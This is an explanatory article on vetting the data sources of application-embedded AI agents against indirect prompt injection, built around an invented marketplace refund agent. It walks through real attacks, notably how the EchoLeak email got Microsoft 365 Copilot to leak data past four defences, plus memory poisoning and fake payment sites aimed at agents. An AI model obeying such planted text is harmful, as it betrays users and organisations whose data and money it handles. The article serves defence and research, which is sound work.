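# Vetting the data sources of AI agents built into applications, to reduce prompt injection

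## How text in an application's data can steer its AI agent

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on an AI system through the material it reads. An attacker can change what the system does, without using it directly, by placing text in an email, shared document or web page that the system will later read. Products with a built-in AI agent are an obvious target because the agent reads a lot of text written by outsiders and can act on it by sending mail, editing records and sometimes paying out money.

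One way to lower the risk is to vet the data by deciding which sources and items may reach the agent, and for what purpose. How much vetting can catch depends on how text gets into the agent.

### Models, tools and context

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On its own, it only produces text, so developers connect it to tools that let it take actions. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* defines a tool as functionality that the developer tells the model it can use. The guide's examples include looking up an account and issuing a refund for a lost order.

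To use one of these tools, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in the values, such as an order number. Ordinary software, not the model, then runs the operation and returns the result. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this as a contract between the application and the model. This arrangement matters for security because every action has to pass through ordinary software before it happens.

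An agent is a language model that has a task and a set of tools and chooses which tools to call. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body, calls the definition unsettled. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) is more optimistic in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, where he defines an agent as a model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

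The model's context is all the text it receives at one step. It contains the operator's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request and the results of every earlier tool call, in one sequence. After each tool call, the model receives everything so far plus the new result.

Some of that text comes from people the user has never met. A data source is any place from which the agent receives text or images, and a connector is the software the application uses to read it. For large stores of documents, applications rely on retrieval, in which software searches the store for passages that match the task and places them in the context, usually without anyone checking them first. Anyone who can put content into a source is a writer of that source, whether or not they own it. For example, most of the content in a mailbox usually comes from people other than its owner.

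### An agent inside a product

A plain chatbot works mostly on what its user types or pastes, and its output is text for that user to judge. An agent built into an application works on the data the product already holds, with the permissions the product already has. Microsoft's documentation for Copilot in Microsoft 365 describes a typical case, in which the assistant draws only on the emails, chats and documents that the user has permission to access. This rule sensibly limits who can see the data, but it doesn't restrict who wrote it, so the assistant can also draw on an email that a stranger sent to the user.

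An invented example will make this easier to follow. Suppose an online marketplace, where independent sellers deal with buyers, builds an agent to settle refund disputes. The agent can read:

- messages and attachments from buyers
- sellers' listings
- the marketplace's order records
- its policy pages
- a courier's tracking feed
- notes on past cases

The agent can also issue refunds and send email. A buyer complains that a lamp arrived broken, and a support worker asks the agent to settle the case.

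1. The application assembles the first context: the marketplace's instructions, the descriptions of the tools and the support worker's request.
2. The model outputs a tool call for the order record. The application fetches the record and adds it to the context.
3. Working from this longer context, the model calls for the buyer's messages and photographs, then the listing, the tracking history and the policy on damaged goods. Retrieval adds notes from two past cases that resemble this one.
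4. The model outputs a call to the refund tool, with an order number and an amount. The application runs it, and the money moves.
5. The model calls the email tool to inform the buyer and the seller.
6. The model outputs a reply with no tool call in it. The loop ends, and the support worker reads two sentences to the effect that the buyer has a full refund.

The support worker typed one line and read a two-line answer. Everything else that shaped the decision came from other sources, and several of the people who wrote it stood to gain or lose money from the outcome. Besides influencing the answer directly, text in the listing can affect which document the model requests next, and that document can affect the refund.

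### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In direct prompt injection, a user enters text meant to override the developer's instructions. These users are mostly attacking their own sessions.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in something the model will retrieve and the victim is someone else. They built mock applications, some on GPT-4, with tools for search, email and note-keeping, and also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time. Invisible text on a web page the user had open could steer Bing Chat's replies. In the mock email program, a planted message got the agent to forward the attack to the user's contacts. Planted text that reached the agent's stored notes survived a reset and affected the agent again when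 it next read them. Bing Chat cut off certain attacks when a user typed them but let the same kind of content through when it was inside a web page.

These were qualitative demonstrations, the mock tools returned prepared content, and the models are long out of date. One of the attacks, on a code-completion product, was much less effective inside larger programs. The lasting contribution is the diagnosis that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so that reading an untrusted document becomes something like running an untrusted program.

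By 2025 the attack had reached mainstream office software. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract private data by sending a single email. It is less clear how common such attacks are. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes rankings of software risks, put prompt injection first among risks to language-model applications in August 2026, for the third year running. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to counter injection, so few clear cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners were overrating the threat.

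In instruction injection, one form of the attack, planted text works as a hidden command to the agent. A planted command may have no effect, and *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack. For example, a seller could leave hostile text in a listing for months while the agent went on settling cases correctly.

An attack can also succeed without containing a command. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that follows its user's intended plan exactly but sends a transfer to a bank account that an attacker supplied. In a related form, called agent data injection, planted text passes for trusted data, such as a sender's name. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) shows this working against coding agents.

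Sahar Abdelnabi, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, now thinks that "instructions hidden in data" is too narrow a description of the problem. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The email contains nothing suspicious, and the agent can't tell from it whether the department head really did approve the refund. A defence that stops the agent from relying on outside content will block the fraud, but also every request where the approval is real. The marketplace has the same problem, because most of its buyers are presumably telling the truth about their lamps.

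### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Software engineers have dealt with a similar problem, SQL injection, for nearly thirty years. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a web form asks for a customer's name and a carelessly written program pastes the answer straight into a query. A visitor who types fragments of SQL instead of a name can then change the query, and perhaps read or alter the whole database.

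Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The program gives the database a command with placeholders in it and supplies the values separately. The database treats anything supplied for a placeholder as a value, whatever characters it contains, so if a visitor types SQL into the name field, the database stores it as a name and doesn't run it.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* calls it dangerous to compare the two, as many engineers do when they assume that prompt injection must have a similar fix. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published the article, by its technical director for platforms research, David C, in December 2025. A database engine carries out instructions and stores or uses data, so an engineer can enforce the difference. A language model processes all its input in the same way, by predicting the next token, and has no equivalent of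 the placeholder for data in a parameterised query. In the article's example, a recruitment system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. That line goes into the same prediction as the recruiter's request.

Developers send text to model providers under separate labels for the operator's instructions, the user's messages and tool results, and the providers train models to give tool results the least authority. But nothing enforces these labels the way a database enforces the separation between commands and data in a parameterised query. The labels become tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and the model has only learned, imperfectly, to respond to them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how models internally represent who is speaking and found that they rely mostly on how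 a text sounds, even when its label contradicts that.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem (2026)*, a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, reports that persistent attackers have consistently got past explicit markers between instructions and data. It conjectures that they will always get past defences inside the model. David C writes that injection "may never be totally mitigated", which leaves room for a better design in future, but an engineer would be unwise to plan around such a design before it exists.

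The analogy also fails in a way that better models would not fix. A database never needs a customer's name to influence which command it runs next, but an agent is useful because what it reads changes what it does. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a submission from the AI company Perplexity to a US government inquiry, that language models have no binary distinction between code and data. To settle disputes, the refund agent has to follow the policy page and let the buyer's complaint affect the result. So even a model that recognised instructions perfectly would still need a way to determine which of its actions each source may influence.

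David C suggests a different comparison, with an older class of flaw known as the confused deputy, in which someone gets a component to use privileges on their behalf that they don't have themselves. The marketplace lets the agent issue refunds but doesn't let buyers do so, and a buyer who can steer the agent can in effect issue them. In conventional software, engineers can fix this flaw, for example by making the deputy check what the original requester is allowed to do. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because no fix removes the confusion, so designers have to make it less likely and limit the damage.

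He advises assuming the worst case, that anyone who can steer the model has direct access to its tools. For the marketplace, that means asking what would happen if any buyer or seller could issue refunds and send email in the company's name. If the business could not survive that, the job may not suit a language model at all. He also endorses a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from some party should drop to that party's privileges. The rule is an attractive default, but applied literally it would stop the refund agent from issuing refunds as soon as it opened the buyer's first message, even though its job is to handle such messages.

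### Where defences act on the loop

David C emphasizes restricting what a system can do more than keeping hostile text away from the model. This suggests that vetting alone may not solve the problem, and engineers usually combine it with defences at later points in the agent's loop.

Vetting happens before text enters the agent's context. The marketplace vets the courier's feed once, when deciding whether to connect it. After that, software vets each result a tool returns, and can withhold an item or pass on only the part the task needs.

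Isolation means designing the system so that untrusted text cannot determine which tool the agent calls next. The marketplace might have one model read the buyer's messages without access to any tools, while a second model, which never receives those messages, decides which tools to call.

Validation means checking content, values or proposed actions against a rule or a trusted record. An application can validate a tool result before the model reads it, but for the refund agent, validation matters most after the model makes a tool call requesting a refund and before the application executes it. The application's code can then compare the amount with the order record and block a $400 refund on a $40 lamp. This check can't establish whether the lamp arrived broken, because the order record doesn't include that information.

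## Why an application cannot guarantee that its data sources are trustworthy

To guarantee that its data sources are trustworthy, an application would have to know that every item is safe when the agent reads it. But its owner approves whole sources, such as a support mailbox or a courier's website, and usually only once, when someone connects the source. That approval can be sensible without establishing who else can write to the source or what they will write next month.

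### Sources with many writers

Companies list their data sources by system, because they buy and connect them that way, but how far to trust a system depends on everyone who can put something into it. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied résumés held by hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Many of them came from applicant tracking systems, the databases where employers keep job applications. New data arrives in these systems daily from job boards, careers pages, staff referrals and links to other companies' software. Anyone who applies for a job can therefore add text to what the engineer connecting the system sees as a single internal database.

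Many products cannot exclude outsiders' text because they are built to read it. A résumé screener has to read what applicants write. Blocking buyers' messages and sellers' listings would protect the marketplace's refund agent from prompt injection through either source, but the agent needs both to settle disputes.

Restricting an application to reputable websites gives only limited protection, because many of them publish whatever their users write. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched the public web for planted instructions. About 18% of the injections in their main dataset were in material that outsiders had posted on a platform, such as job adverts and marketplace listings. These injections were on 2,058 pages across only 25 hosts (a host is, roughly, one site's address). An application that approves sources by host has to accept or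 reject all of a platform's contributors together.

Social media has the same problem, because a platform being well known does not help in judging a particular post. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes how the security company Zenity used emails and posts on X to hijack two AI browser products, ChatGPT Atlas and Claude in Chrome. Its demonstrations included account takeovers and unauthorised Amazon purchases.

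### Sources that change after approval

A reviewer who approves a web page can only judge what it contains that day, and the page may change later. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 pages in October 2025, then looked for older copies in the Internet Archive. Of the 8,620 pages with copies from about a year earlier, 5,672 already contained an injection and 2,948, about a third, did not. A reviewer who checked one of those 2,948 pages in October 2024 would have found nothing wrong and reasonably approved it. All of these pages ended up with an injection, so the figure doesn't show how often a clean page later gains one, which is presumably very rare.

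Permissions can change too, even if the content stays the same. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome. Any other extension in the same browser could forge a user's click and start one of the assistant's built-in tasks, which could make it read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default, and critical once the user turns on a mode that lets the assistant act without asking. Turning on that mode doesn't change the other extensions, but it makes them a greater risk than they were when they were approved.

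Trusted accounts are hard to rely on for a similar reason. The assistant registered a click but never checked that the user had made it, and a login shows only that somebody has the right credentials. Suppose an attacker steals the password of a seller who has traded on the marketplace for ten years without a complaint, and rewrites the shop's listings. Every identity check still passes, and the seller's good record makes the new text look more reliable than a stranger's. A stolen staff account would be worse, because staff can edit the policy pages.

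### Text that has lost its origin

Applications often give a model processed text instead of the original document. Software extracts the text, cuts it into passages and indexes them. Sometimes another model writes a summary, or the agent saves notes for later. Any of these steps can lose information needed to check the source later, such as who wrote a sentence. Suppose the refund agent closes a case and saves a note that the seller's packaging was at fault. That claim may have come from the buyer's message, but the next time the agent retrieves the note, it looks like the marketplace's own finding.

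Khodayari and colleagues tested how converting web pages to plain text affects whether models follow injections. They asked 13 models to summarize pages containing injections. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs when given plain text, but in only 1.1% when given the page's HTML, which includes its layout and formatting code. This is probably because most of the injections were invisible to human visitors, and the HTML contains signs of that which plain text lacks. The comparison is a bit unfair, because a fifth of the HTML runs ended in errors, mainly on pages too long for the model. But a more compact snapshot of the page's structure also gave 1.1%, with few errors, so the difference is probably real.

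A false record planted in an agent's memory can affect the agent long after the attacker has gone, as Greshake and colleagues showed with stored notes in 2023. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an attack called MINJA, which plants such records through ordinary-looking queries. In tests on three models, all now old, MINJA planted the record more than 95% of the time and achieved the attacker's goal more than 70% of the time. A later paper on agents for health records points out that those tests used idealised conditions, so the rates are probably too high for a real product.

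### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a vulnerability that combines several of these problems in one widely used product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found it in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the team's own account.

Only people inside an organisation can ask its Copilot questions, but the sources Copilot searches include the employee's mailbox, which accepts mail from anyone. The attacker didn't need an account or malware, and the victim didn't need to click on anything.

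The email had to come up in a search, so the researchers wrote a long one covering many subjects employees ask about. When an employee later asked about one of them, Copilot put the outsider's text into the same context as the company's internal documents. The text caused Copilot to hide sensitive information inside a web address in its answer. The employee's browser requested that address automatically, which sent the information to the attacker.

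Four defences stood in the way.

| Defence | What it was for | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for injected prompts | Keeping hostile text away from the model | The email read like an ordinary request to its human recipient |
| Link redaction | Removing external links from Copilot's answers | The filter recognised only some ways of writing a link |
| Content security policy, a list of domains from which the browser may load images | Stopping the browser from contacting an attacker's server | A Microsoft service on the list would fetch outside addresses on request |
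| References to sources | Showing the employee which items an answer drew on | The planted text got Copilot to leave the email out |

The classifier's task was the hardest. Work email is full of requests, and Ravia thinks a message like this one is inherently difficult to detect because its instructions could just as well be meant for the person who receives it. The link filter and the list of domains failed because of more ordinary problems that engineers know how to fix.

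The attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched to answer the question, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The context holds only part of the company's data, but Copilot fetches what the employee is working on, which is often what an attacker would want. As far as Ravia's team knows, neither administrator settings nor careful use would have prevented the attack.

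*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the first repairs to April 2025 and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on 11 June. According to the paper, Copilot now strips some kinds of links and images from incoming external content, and Microsoft has reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain contexts. Strangers can still write to the mailbox, but the repairs limit what their text can do once it is there.

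GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the flaw, lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from NIST, the US standards institute. The scores differ mostly because Microsoft judged that the flaw lets an attacker reach beyond the vulnerable component, which seems right for an email that could extract internal files. The record also lists exploitation as "none", and Microsoft has confirmed that no customers were affected.

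Sources differ somewhat on how new EchoLeak was. Reddy and Gujral describe such attacks as largely theoretical before it, while Willison calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Both can be right if EchoLeak was new in needing no click from the user and in affecting such a large product.

### The arithmetic of exposure

The EchoLeak attack needed only one email. Even when nobody is targeting it, an agent that reads a lot will probably encounter something hostile eventually. If each item independently has the same small chance *p* of being hostile, the chance that at least one of *n* items is hostile is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

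Suppose 1 item in 100,000 is hostile and the agent reads 10,000 items a day. The chance that none of a day's items are hostile is 0.99999 to the power of 10,000, or about 90.5%, which leaves a 9.5% chance of at least one hostile item. Over 30 days, the agent reads 300,000 items, of which three are hostile on average, and the chance of at least one rises to 95%.

The rate is an assumption, but it isn't far from the rate on the open web, where Khodayari and colleagues found 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses, or about 1 in 124,000.

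A filter helps, though less than its catch rate suggests. With the same volume of reading, the chance that at least one hostile item gets through is:

| Filter | In a day | In 30 days | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Catches 90% of hostile items | 1.0% | 26% | 97% |
| Catches 99% of hostile items | 0.1% | 3.0% | 31% |

To keep the yearly chance below 1%, the filter could miss no more than about one hostile item in 3,600.

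The formula assumes that injections are independent, but real ones aren't, partly because they cluster. The 9,676 pages were on just 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the study. For the same average rate, clustering makes most agents less likely to encounter any injection, but makes much heavier exposure likely for a few. An agent that works on one of those hosts all day, for example, might encounter hundreds.

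Targeted attacks violate the assumption more severely. An attacker who wants a refund from the marketplace writes directly to the agent that issues refunds, and can send another message if the first fails. The EchoLeak email was also written to turn up in searches. A targeted agent has a nearly 100% chance of encountering hostile text, however rare such text is elsewhere. So the table is a guide only to background exposure.

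An agent that reads an injection doesn't always follow it. In Khodayari and colleagues' tests, small models reading plain text followed 8% of injections, the highest rate for any group of models. At that rate, an agent without a filter has about a 21% chance of following at least one injection within 30 days. For the commercial closed models, which followed 0.6% of injections, the chance is about 2%. The tests used a simple summarising task and mostly crude injections, so these figures don't apply to a skilled attacker who revises the text until it works.

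### What researchers have counted

Khodayari and colleagues drew most of their data from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched about half of its October 2025 edition for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and found 27,860 matches, many of them in tutorials or news stories about prompt injection. They reviewed the matches, partly in groups that shared a pattern, and confirmed 12,075 injections.

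Site operators had put about 80% of these on their own pages. Two more search services, which scan internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387. The researchers sorted these by purpose, placing some in more than one category. The largest group, 8,894, were meant to disrupt AI systems, for example by making them produce junk. Another 4,093 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 to expose bots. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or hidden instructions.

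So much of what the study counts as prompt injection is website owners trying to keep scrapers away. Some text addressed to machines is meant to help them. The security research group Unit 42, for example, opens its report on web injections by telling AI agents to treat the examples as educational. Text of these kinds poses little threat to a refund agent, though it could still stop the agent from working properly, for instance by making it produce random numbers.

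The count is a minimum. The search covered known phrases on public pages, so it would miss unusual wording, most text in languages other than English, anything behind a login and any site that shows AI agents a different page. It would also miss false statements of fact, which need not contain a suspicious phrase. For example, somebody could tamper with the courier's feed so that a lost parcel appeared as delivered.

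Google scanned the same archive in 2026. It searched for phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent behind each match, and then had people review the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to keep AI agents away. The few attempts at theft or destruction looked mostly like experiments by individuals. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so the rise could be from a very small base.

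Zhang and colleagues examined 196,682 résumés, some going back to 2019. Their detector first looks for text that a human reader wouldn't see, then uses a language model to judge whether that text is an attempt to manipulate screening. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%, more than a thousand times the rate for web pages.

Over 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instructions, only additions such as hidden lists of skills and invented experience. This is task tampering, which changes the outcome of the agent's existing task without giving it a new one. The rate for hidden instructions alone is roughly 1 in 1,400 résumés, still far above the rate on the web.

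The practice is also older than AI screening. In the dataset that goes back furthest, the rate was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, when applicants were presumably trying to fool keyword searches. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% by the end of 2025. The researchers suspect that applicants became more careful as employers began to notice the practice.

Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound, which seems too confident, though "around 1%" is fair. Their manual checks suggest that about one in seven flagged résumés was a false positive, and removing those would lower the rate to 0.9%. The true rate could also be several times higher. They found nothing hidden in 100 résumés that their detectors had passed, but a sample that small can't rule out hidden content in up to about 3% of such résumés.

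### Evidence of harm

These counts are not evidence that anyone lost anything, because planted text may have no effect. The model followed the planted instruction in 81 of Khodayari and colleagues' 5,200 test runs.

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how adding self-promotional text, but no new qualifications, to a résumé affects a candidate's ranking. The text reliably helped when the candidates were about equally good and few of them used it. When the candidates differed in quality, it helped less on average, though it sometimes lifted a weaker candidate above a stronger one. The effect depends on how many others are cheating, and a count of doctored résumés can't show how many hiring decisions changed.

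Scams aimed at agents have been found on the live web. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) describes two. The first was a fake documentation site for a programming library, with instructions for agents to buy a $3 licence key. The attacker had also set up ten repositories on GitHub, a reputable site, that led to similar pages. The second was an imitation of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with instructions for agents to treat it as the real site.

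Zscaler built a test agent that could browse and pay, and ran it on the first site with 26 models. With four of them, the agent made the payment. On the second site, two of the 26 models accepted the fake as genuine in at least one version of the test. Zscaler ran the payment test in a sandbox with no real money and set no spending limit, though most businesses would set one.

Zscaler's report doesn't show that the campaigns caused financial losses. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media reports that none was for the small amount the site asked for, and Zscaler suspects that the attacker had used the wallet for something else before. Yet OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public database of incidents, states that the campaigns resulted in financial losses. Someone counting incidents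 from the database would therefore count a laboratory result as a theft.

Prompt injection attacks may become more common. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports that criminals now advertise injection tools by subscription, although this is not yet evidence that anyone has been harmed by them. Attacks can also do more harm when an agent has more capabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* quotes a researcher at the security company Forcepoint who considers an agent that only summarises low-risk, and one that can send email or process payments a high-impact target.

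The lack of recorded victims is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence that there were none, because the only unusual thing an employee hit by EchoLeak would have seen is, at most, a broken image.

### Sources that an application can vet well

Some sources are less exposed than a mailbox. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of injection on the 10,000 most popular sites, and comparatively low rates in banking and air travel, which they attributed to tighter operational controls. Job listing and shopping sites had higher rates even among the most popular sites, as expected where outsiders supply the content.

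Inside a company, the best candidates are sources with few writers, all of them known. The marketplace's policy pages might have five editors in one department. For a source like that, vetting can come close to a guarantee, under some fairly strict conditions:

- Software enforces who can write to the source, and its owner can name every one of them.
- The writers compose the text themselves and don't paste in material from outsiders.
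- A second person reviews each change before the agent can read it.
- The editors' accounts have strong sign-in protection, and the company closes them promptly when people leave.
- Nothing flows in automatically from other systems, including the agent's own notes.

Vetting probably fails most easily when a data source contains material pasted in from elsewhere. Any buyer on a marketplace can add text to its order records, even though the marketplace's own software creates them, because each record includes the delivery note that the buyer typed at checkout. The marketplace could fix this by letting the agent see only the fields that its own software fills in, such as the price and the date.

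Adding even a small closed source can make open sources less dangerous. When Zscaler gave its test agent the official DeBank site for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the fake site.

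## Listing the sources, their writers and what each may decide

Vetting starts with an inventory of everything the agent can read. The inventory needs a row for each field, not just for each system, because a single record can have several writers. In the marketplace's order record, for example, the buyer writes the delivery note.

### What to record about each field

Each row should record:

- who can write to the field, including anyone who can do so through another system
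- how the application authenticates the writer, for example by a login
- whether the content can change after someone has approved it
- what the field feeds, meaning the tool calls, replies and stored notes its content can end up in
- which decisions it may settle

An engineer can usually look up who writes to a field and where its content goes. But someone responsible for refunds has to say which decisions the field may settle, because that is a business question. A source's authority is its right, set by the user or operator, to settle a particular decision.

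An email needs at least two rows. The receiving mail server can check the sender field against the domain the message came from, but nobody checks the body, which can contain any text, including a forged sender's name. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* explains that agents and their users both rely on details of origin to decide what to trust, so a forged name gives the attacker's content someone else's authority. With a single row for "email", an engineer could not record that the application trusts the mail server's check of the sender but not any claim in the body about who sent it.

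Business records can mix writers even more thoroughly. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built a simulated marketplace to test agents that settle disputes. (They work at Amazon and are not the team that studied résumés.) In one case, about a used camera, labelling either the evidence record or the dispute record with one writer would be wrong. The evidence record holds the seller's own test results and the platform's verified description of the seller's photographs. The dispute record holds the buyer's claim, the seller's response and the amount in dispute.

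Software can enforce part of this split. *SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a defence that collects identity fields, such as email addresses and account numbers, from trusted tools' results and keeps them apart from free text that an attacker could have written. If the agent tries to act on a target that the user didn't name, the target normally has to come from an identity field and not appear in the free text. The defence assumes that attackers can't choose what goes into the identity fields. The marketplace would have to check that assumption, because sellers presumably choose their own shop names.

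### The refund agent's inventory

For the invented refund agent, the inventory might look like this.

| Field | Who can write it | How the writer is authenticated | Can it change later? | What it feeds | What it may settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email: sender | Whoever sends the message | Mail server checks the domain | No | Matching the message to an account | Which address wrote, if the check passes |
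| Email: body | Whoever sends the message | Only through the sender field | No | Summary of the complaint | What the buyer says is wrong and what they want |
| Buyer's photographs | Buyer | Buyer's login | No | Assessment of the damage | Nothing alone; they are evidence |
| Listing text | Seller | Seller's login | Live page yes, saved copy no | Comparison with the complaint | What the seller promised, from the copy saved at the sale |
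| Order record: price paid | Payment software | Internal service account | Only through a logged correction | Refund amount | The most the agent can refund |
| Order record: delivery note | Buyer, at checkout | Buyer's login | No | Instructions to the courier | Where to leave the parcel |
| Tracking status | Courier's staff and systems | Courier's access key | Yes | Check that the parcel arrived | What the courier recorded |
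| Policy page | Five editors | Staff login and a second reviewer | Yes, after review | Choice of remedy | Which remedy applies |
| Notes on past cases | The agent, using any field above | None for the original writer | Yes | Later cases, through retrieval | Nothing |

A source can have authority even when its writer has an interest in the outcome. The seller wrote the listing to sell a lamp, but it is still the right record of what the seller promised, provided the agent reads the copy saved at the time of sale. If the agent read the live page instead, a seller could wait for a complaint and then add the defect to the description.

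No row establishes whether the lamp arrived broken. The buyer's photographs are evidence that it did, but the seller may have photographs that suggest otherwise. The marketplace has to decide how to resolve such conflicts and write the rule into its policy. Under the policy in Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the buyer's evidence of an item's condition on arrival outweighs the seller's evidence from before shipping. That is generous to buyers, and a business could reasonably choose differently, but the agent needs some such rule to settle the dispute.

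Working backwards from the agent's tools also helps. A refund call needs an order number and an amount, and an email call needs a recipient and some text. If nobody can say which field should supply one of those values, the inventory is incomplete.

### Why "trusted or untrusted" is too coarse

A buyer on a marketplace has authority over their own complaint but not over the refund amount. Many defences label each source as either trusted or untrusted, and neither label fits the buyer. If the marketplace labels the buyer's message untrusted and keeps it from influencing any action, the agent can't handle complaints. If it labels the message trusted, the buyer can set the refund amount.

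A source may be allowed to decide one part of a tool call but not another. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page should determine the body of the email but never the recipient. A rule that allows or blocks the whole call must either stop the task or let the page change the recipient. Their system, PACT, gives each value in a call a role, such as "target" or "content", and checks whether the value's source may fill that role.

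Trusted sources can also supply the wrong value. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe an agent that is asked to send a summary to the user's manager but picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is a legitimate source, so a check on provenance alone accepts the address. Such a check let through all 50 test attacks of this kind. Their system, IntentFlow, blocked all 50 by also comparing each value with what the user had asked for, although they gave it a correct record of the user's intent. In the marketplace, the equivalent mistake would be to refund the price of the buyer's other order. That price is genuine and comes from the right database, but it should not determine this refund.

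### Defining injection by authority

The usual definition of prompt injection, as in *On Task, Off Track* (2026), covers only planted instructions. Agents often have good reason to follow other instructions they find in data. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to follow a recipe. The recipe's writer has no login or special rights, but the agent should still bake at the stated temperature. The paper concludes that a prompt inside external data is necessary for an injection but not sufficient.

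Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, define indirect prompt injection by who issued the command. An agent is the victim of one when it acts on a command from a source that nobody authorised to give it. One author went through all 45 injection tasks in two widely used benchmarks and found a plausible legitimate reason for each requested action. For instance, someone might transfer money in small instalments to stay under a daily limit. Such reasons are easy to invent, but the exercise shows that an attack can't be identified from the requested action alone.

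Zhang and colleagues extend this from commands to every kind of influence. In their definition, external content is an injection when it attempts to influence a decision that its source isn't authorised to determine. A case belongs in their benchmark if it meets three conditions:

1. The attacker controls content that the agent encounters during an ordinary task, and writes it using only what someone in the attacker's role would know, or could make up.
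2. The user's request either fixes the decision or names a record or procedure that settles it, and the attacker wants a different result.
3. Accepting the content would produce a harmful outcome that the researchers defined in advance.

In their main example, a user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. In the evidence, the buyer claims $1,074.99, supposedly because the policy adds a $175 repair cost. This is task tampering, as with the doctored résumés, because the agent was going to issue a refund anyway and the buyer only tries to change the amount.

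The definition separates injection from misinformation, which is a false claim about something the source has authority over. If the user asks only for the buyer's stated reason for wanting a refund, a lie about damage is misinformation, because the buyer is the right source for that answer.

| What the buyer writes | Is it a command? | Is it the buyer's to decide? | Under the authority definition |
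|---|---|---|---|
| A demand that the agent refund more than the order record allows | Yes | No | Injection |
| A false claim that the policy adds repair costs | No | No | Injection |
| A false account of the damage, when the task is to record the buyer's account | No | Yes | Misinformation |
| A request for a replacement instead of a refund | Yes | Yes, as a preference | Ordinary content |

Software can reject the $1,074.99 by checking it against the order record, with no information about the damage or the buyer's honesty. Detecting misinformation, however, usually takes independent evidence, which a marketplace often doesn't have.

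Taken literally, the definition could also cover an honest buyer who has misread the refund policy. Calling that an "attack" is odd, but it makes little difference to the defence, because the agent should use the order record either way.

### How the benchmark works

Most earlier benchmarks tested defences against planted commands that redirect the agent to a new task. Zhang and colleagues built theirs to check whether defences that pass such tests also stop task tampering.

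It has 90 cases in three simulated settings: 28 in an office, 31 in a software project and 31 in a marketplace. The attacker is always a normal participant, such as a vendor, outside contributor or buyer. They can write only where that role normally writes, and they don't know the user's exact task. The researchers set rules for which sources outrank which. In the marketplace, for example, platform policies, verified data and the listing at the time of sale outrank what either party claims.

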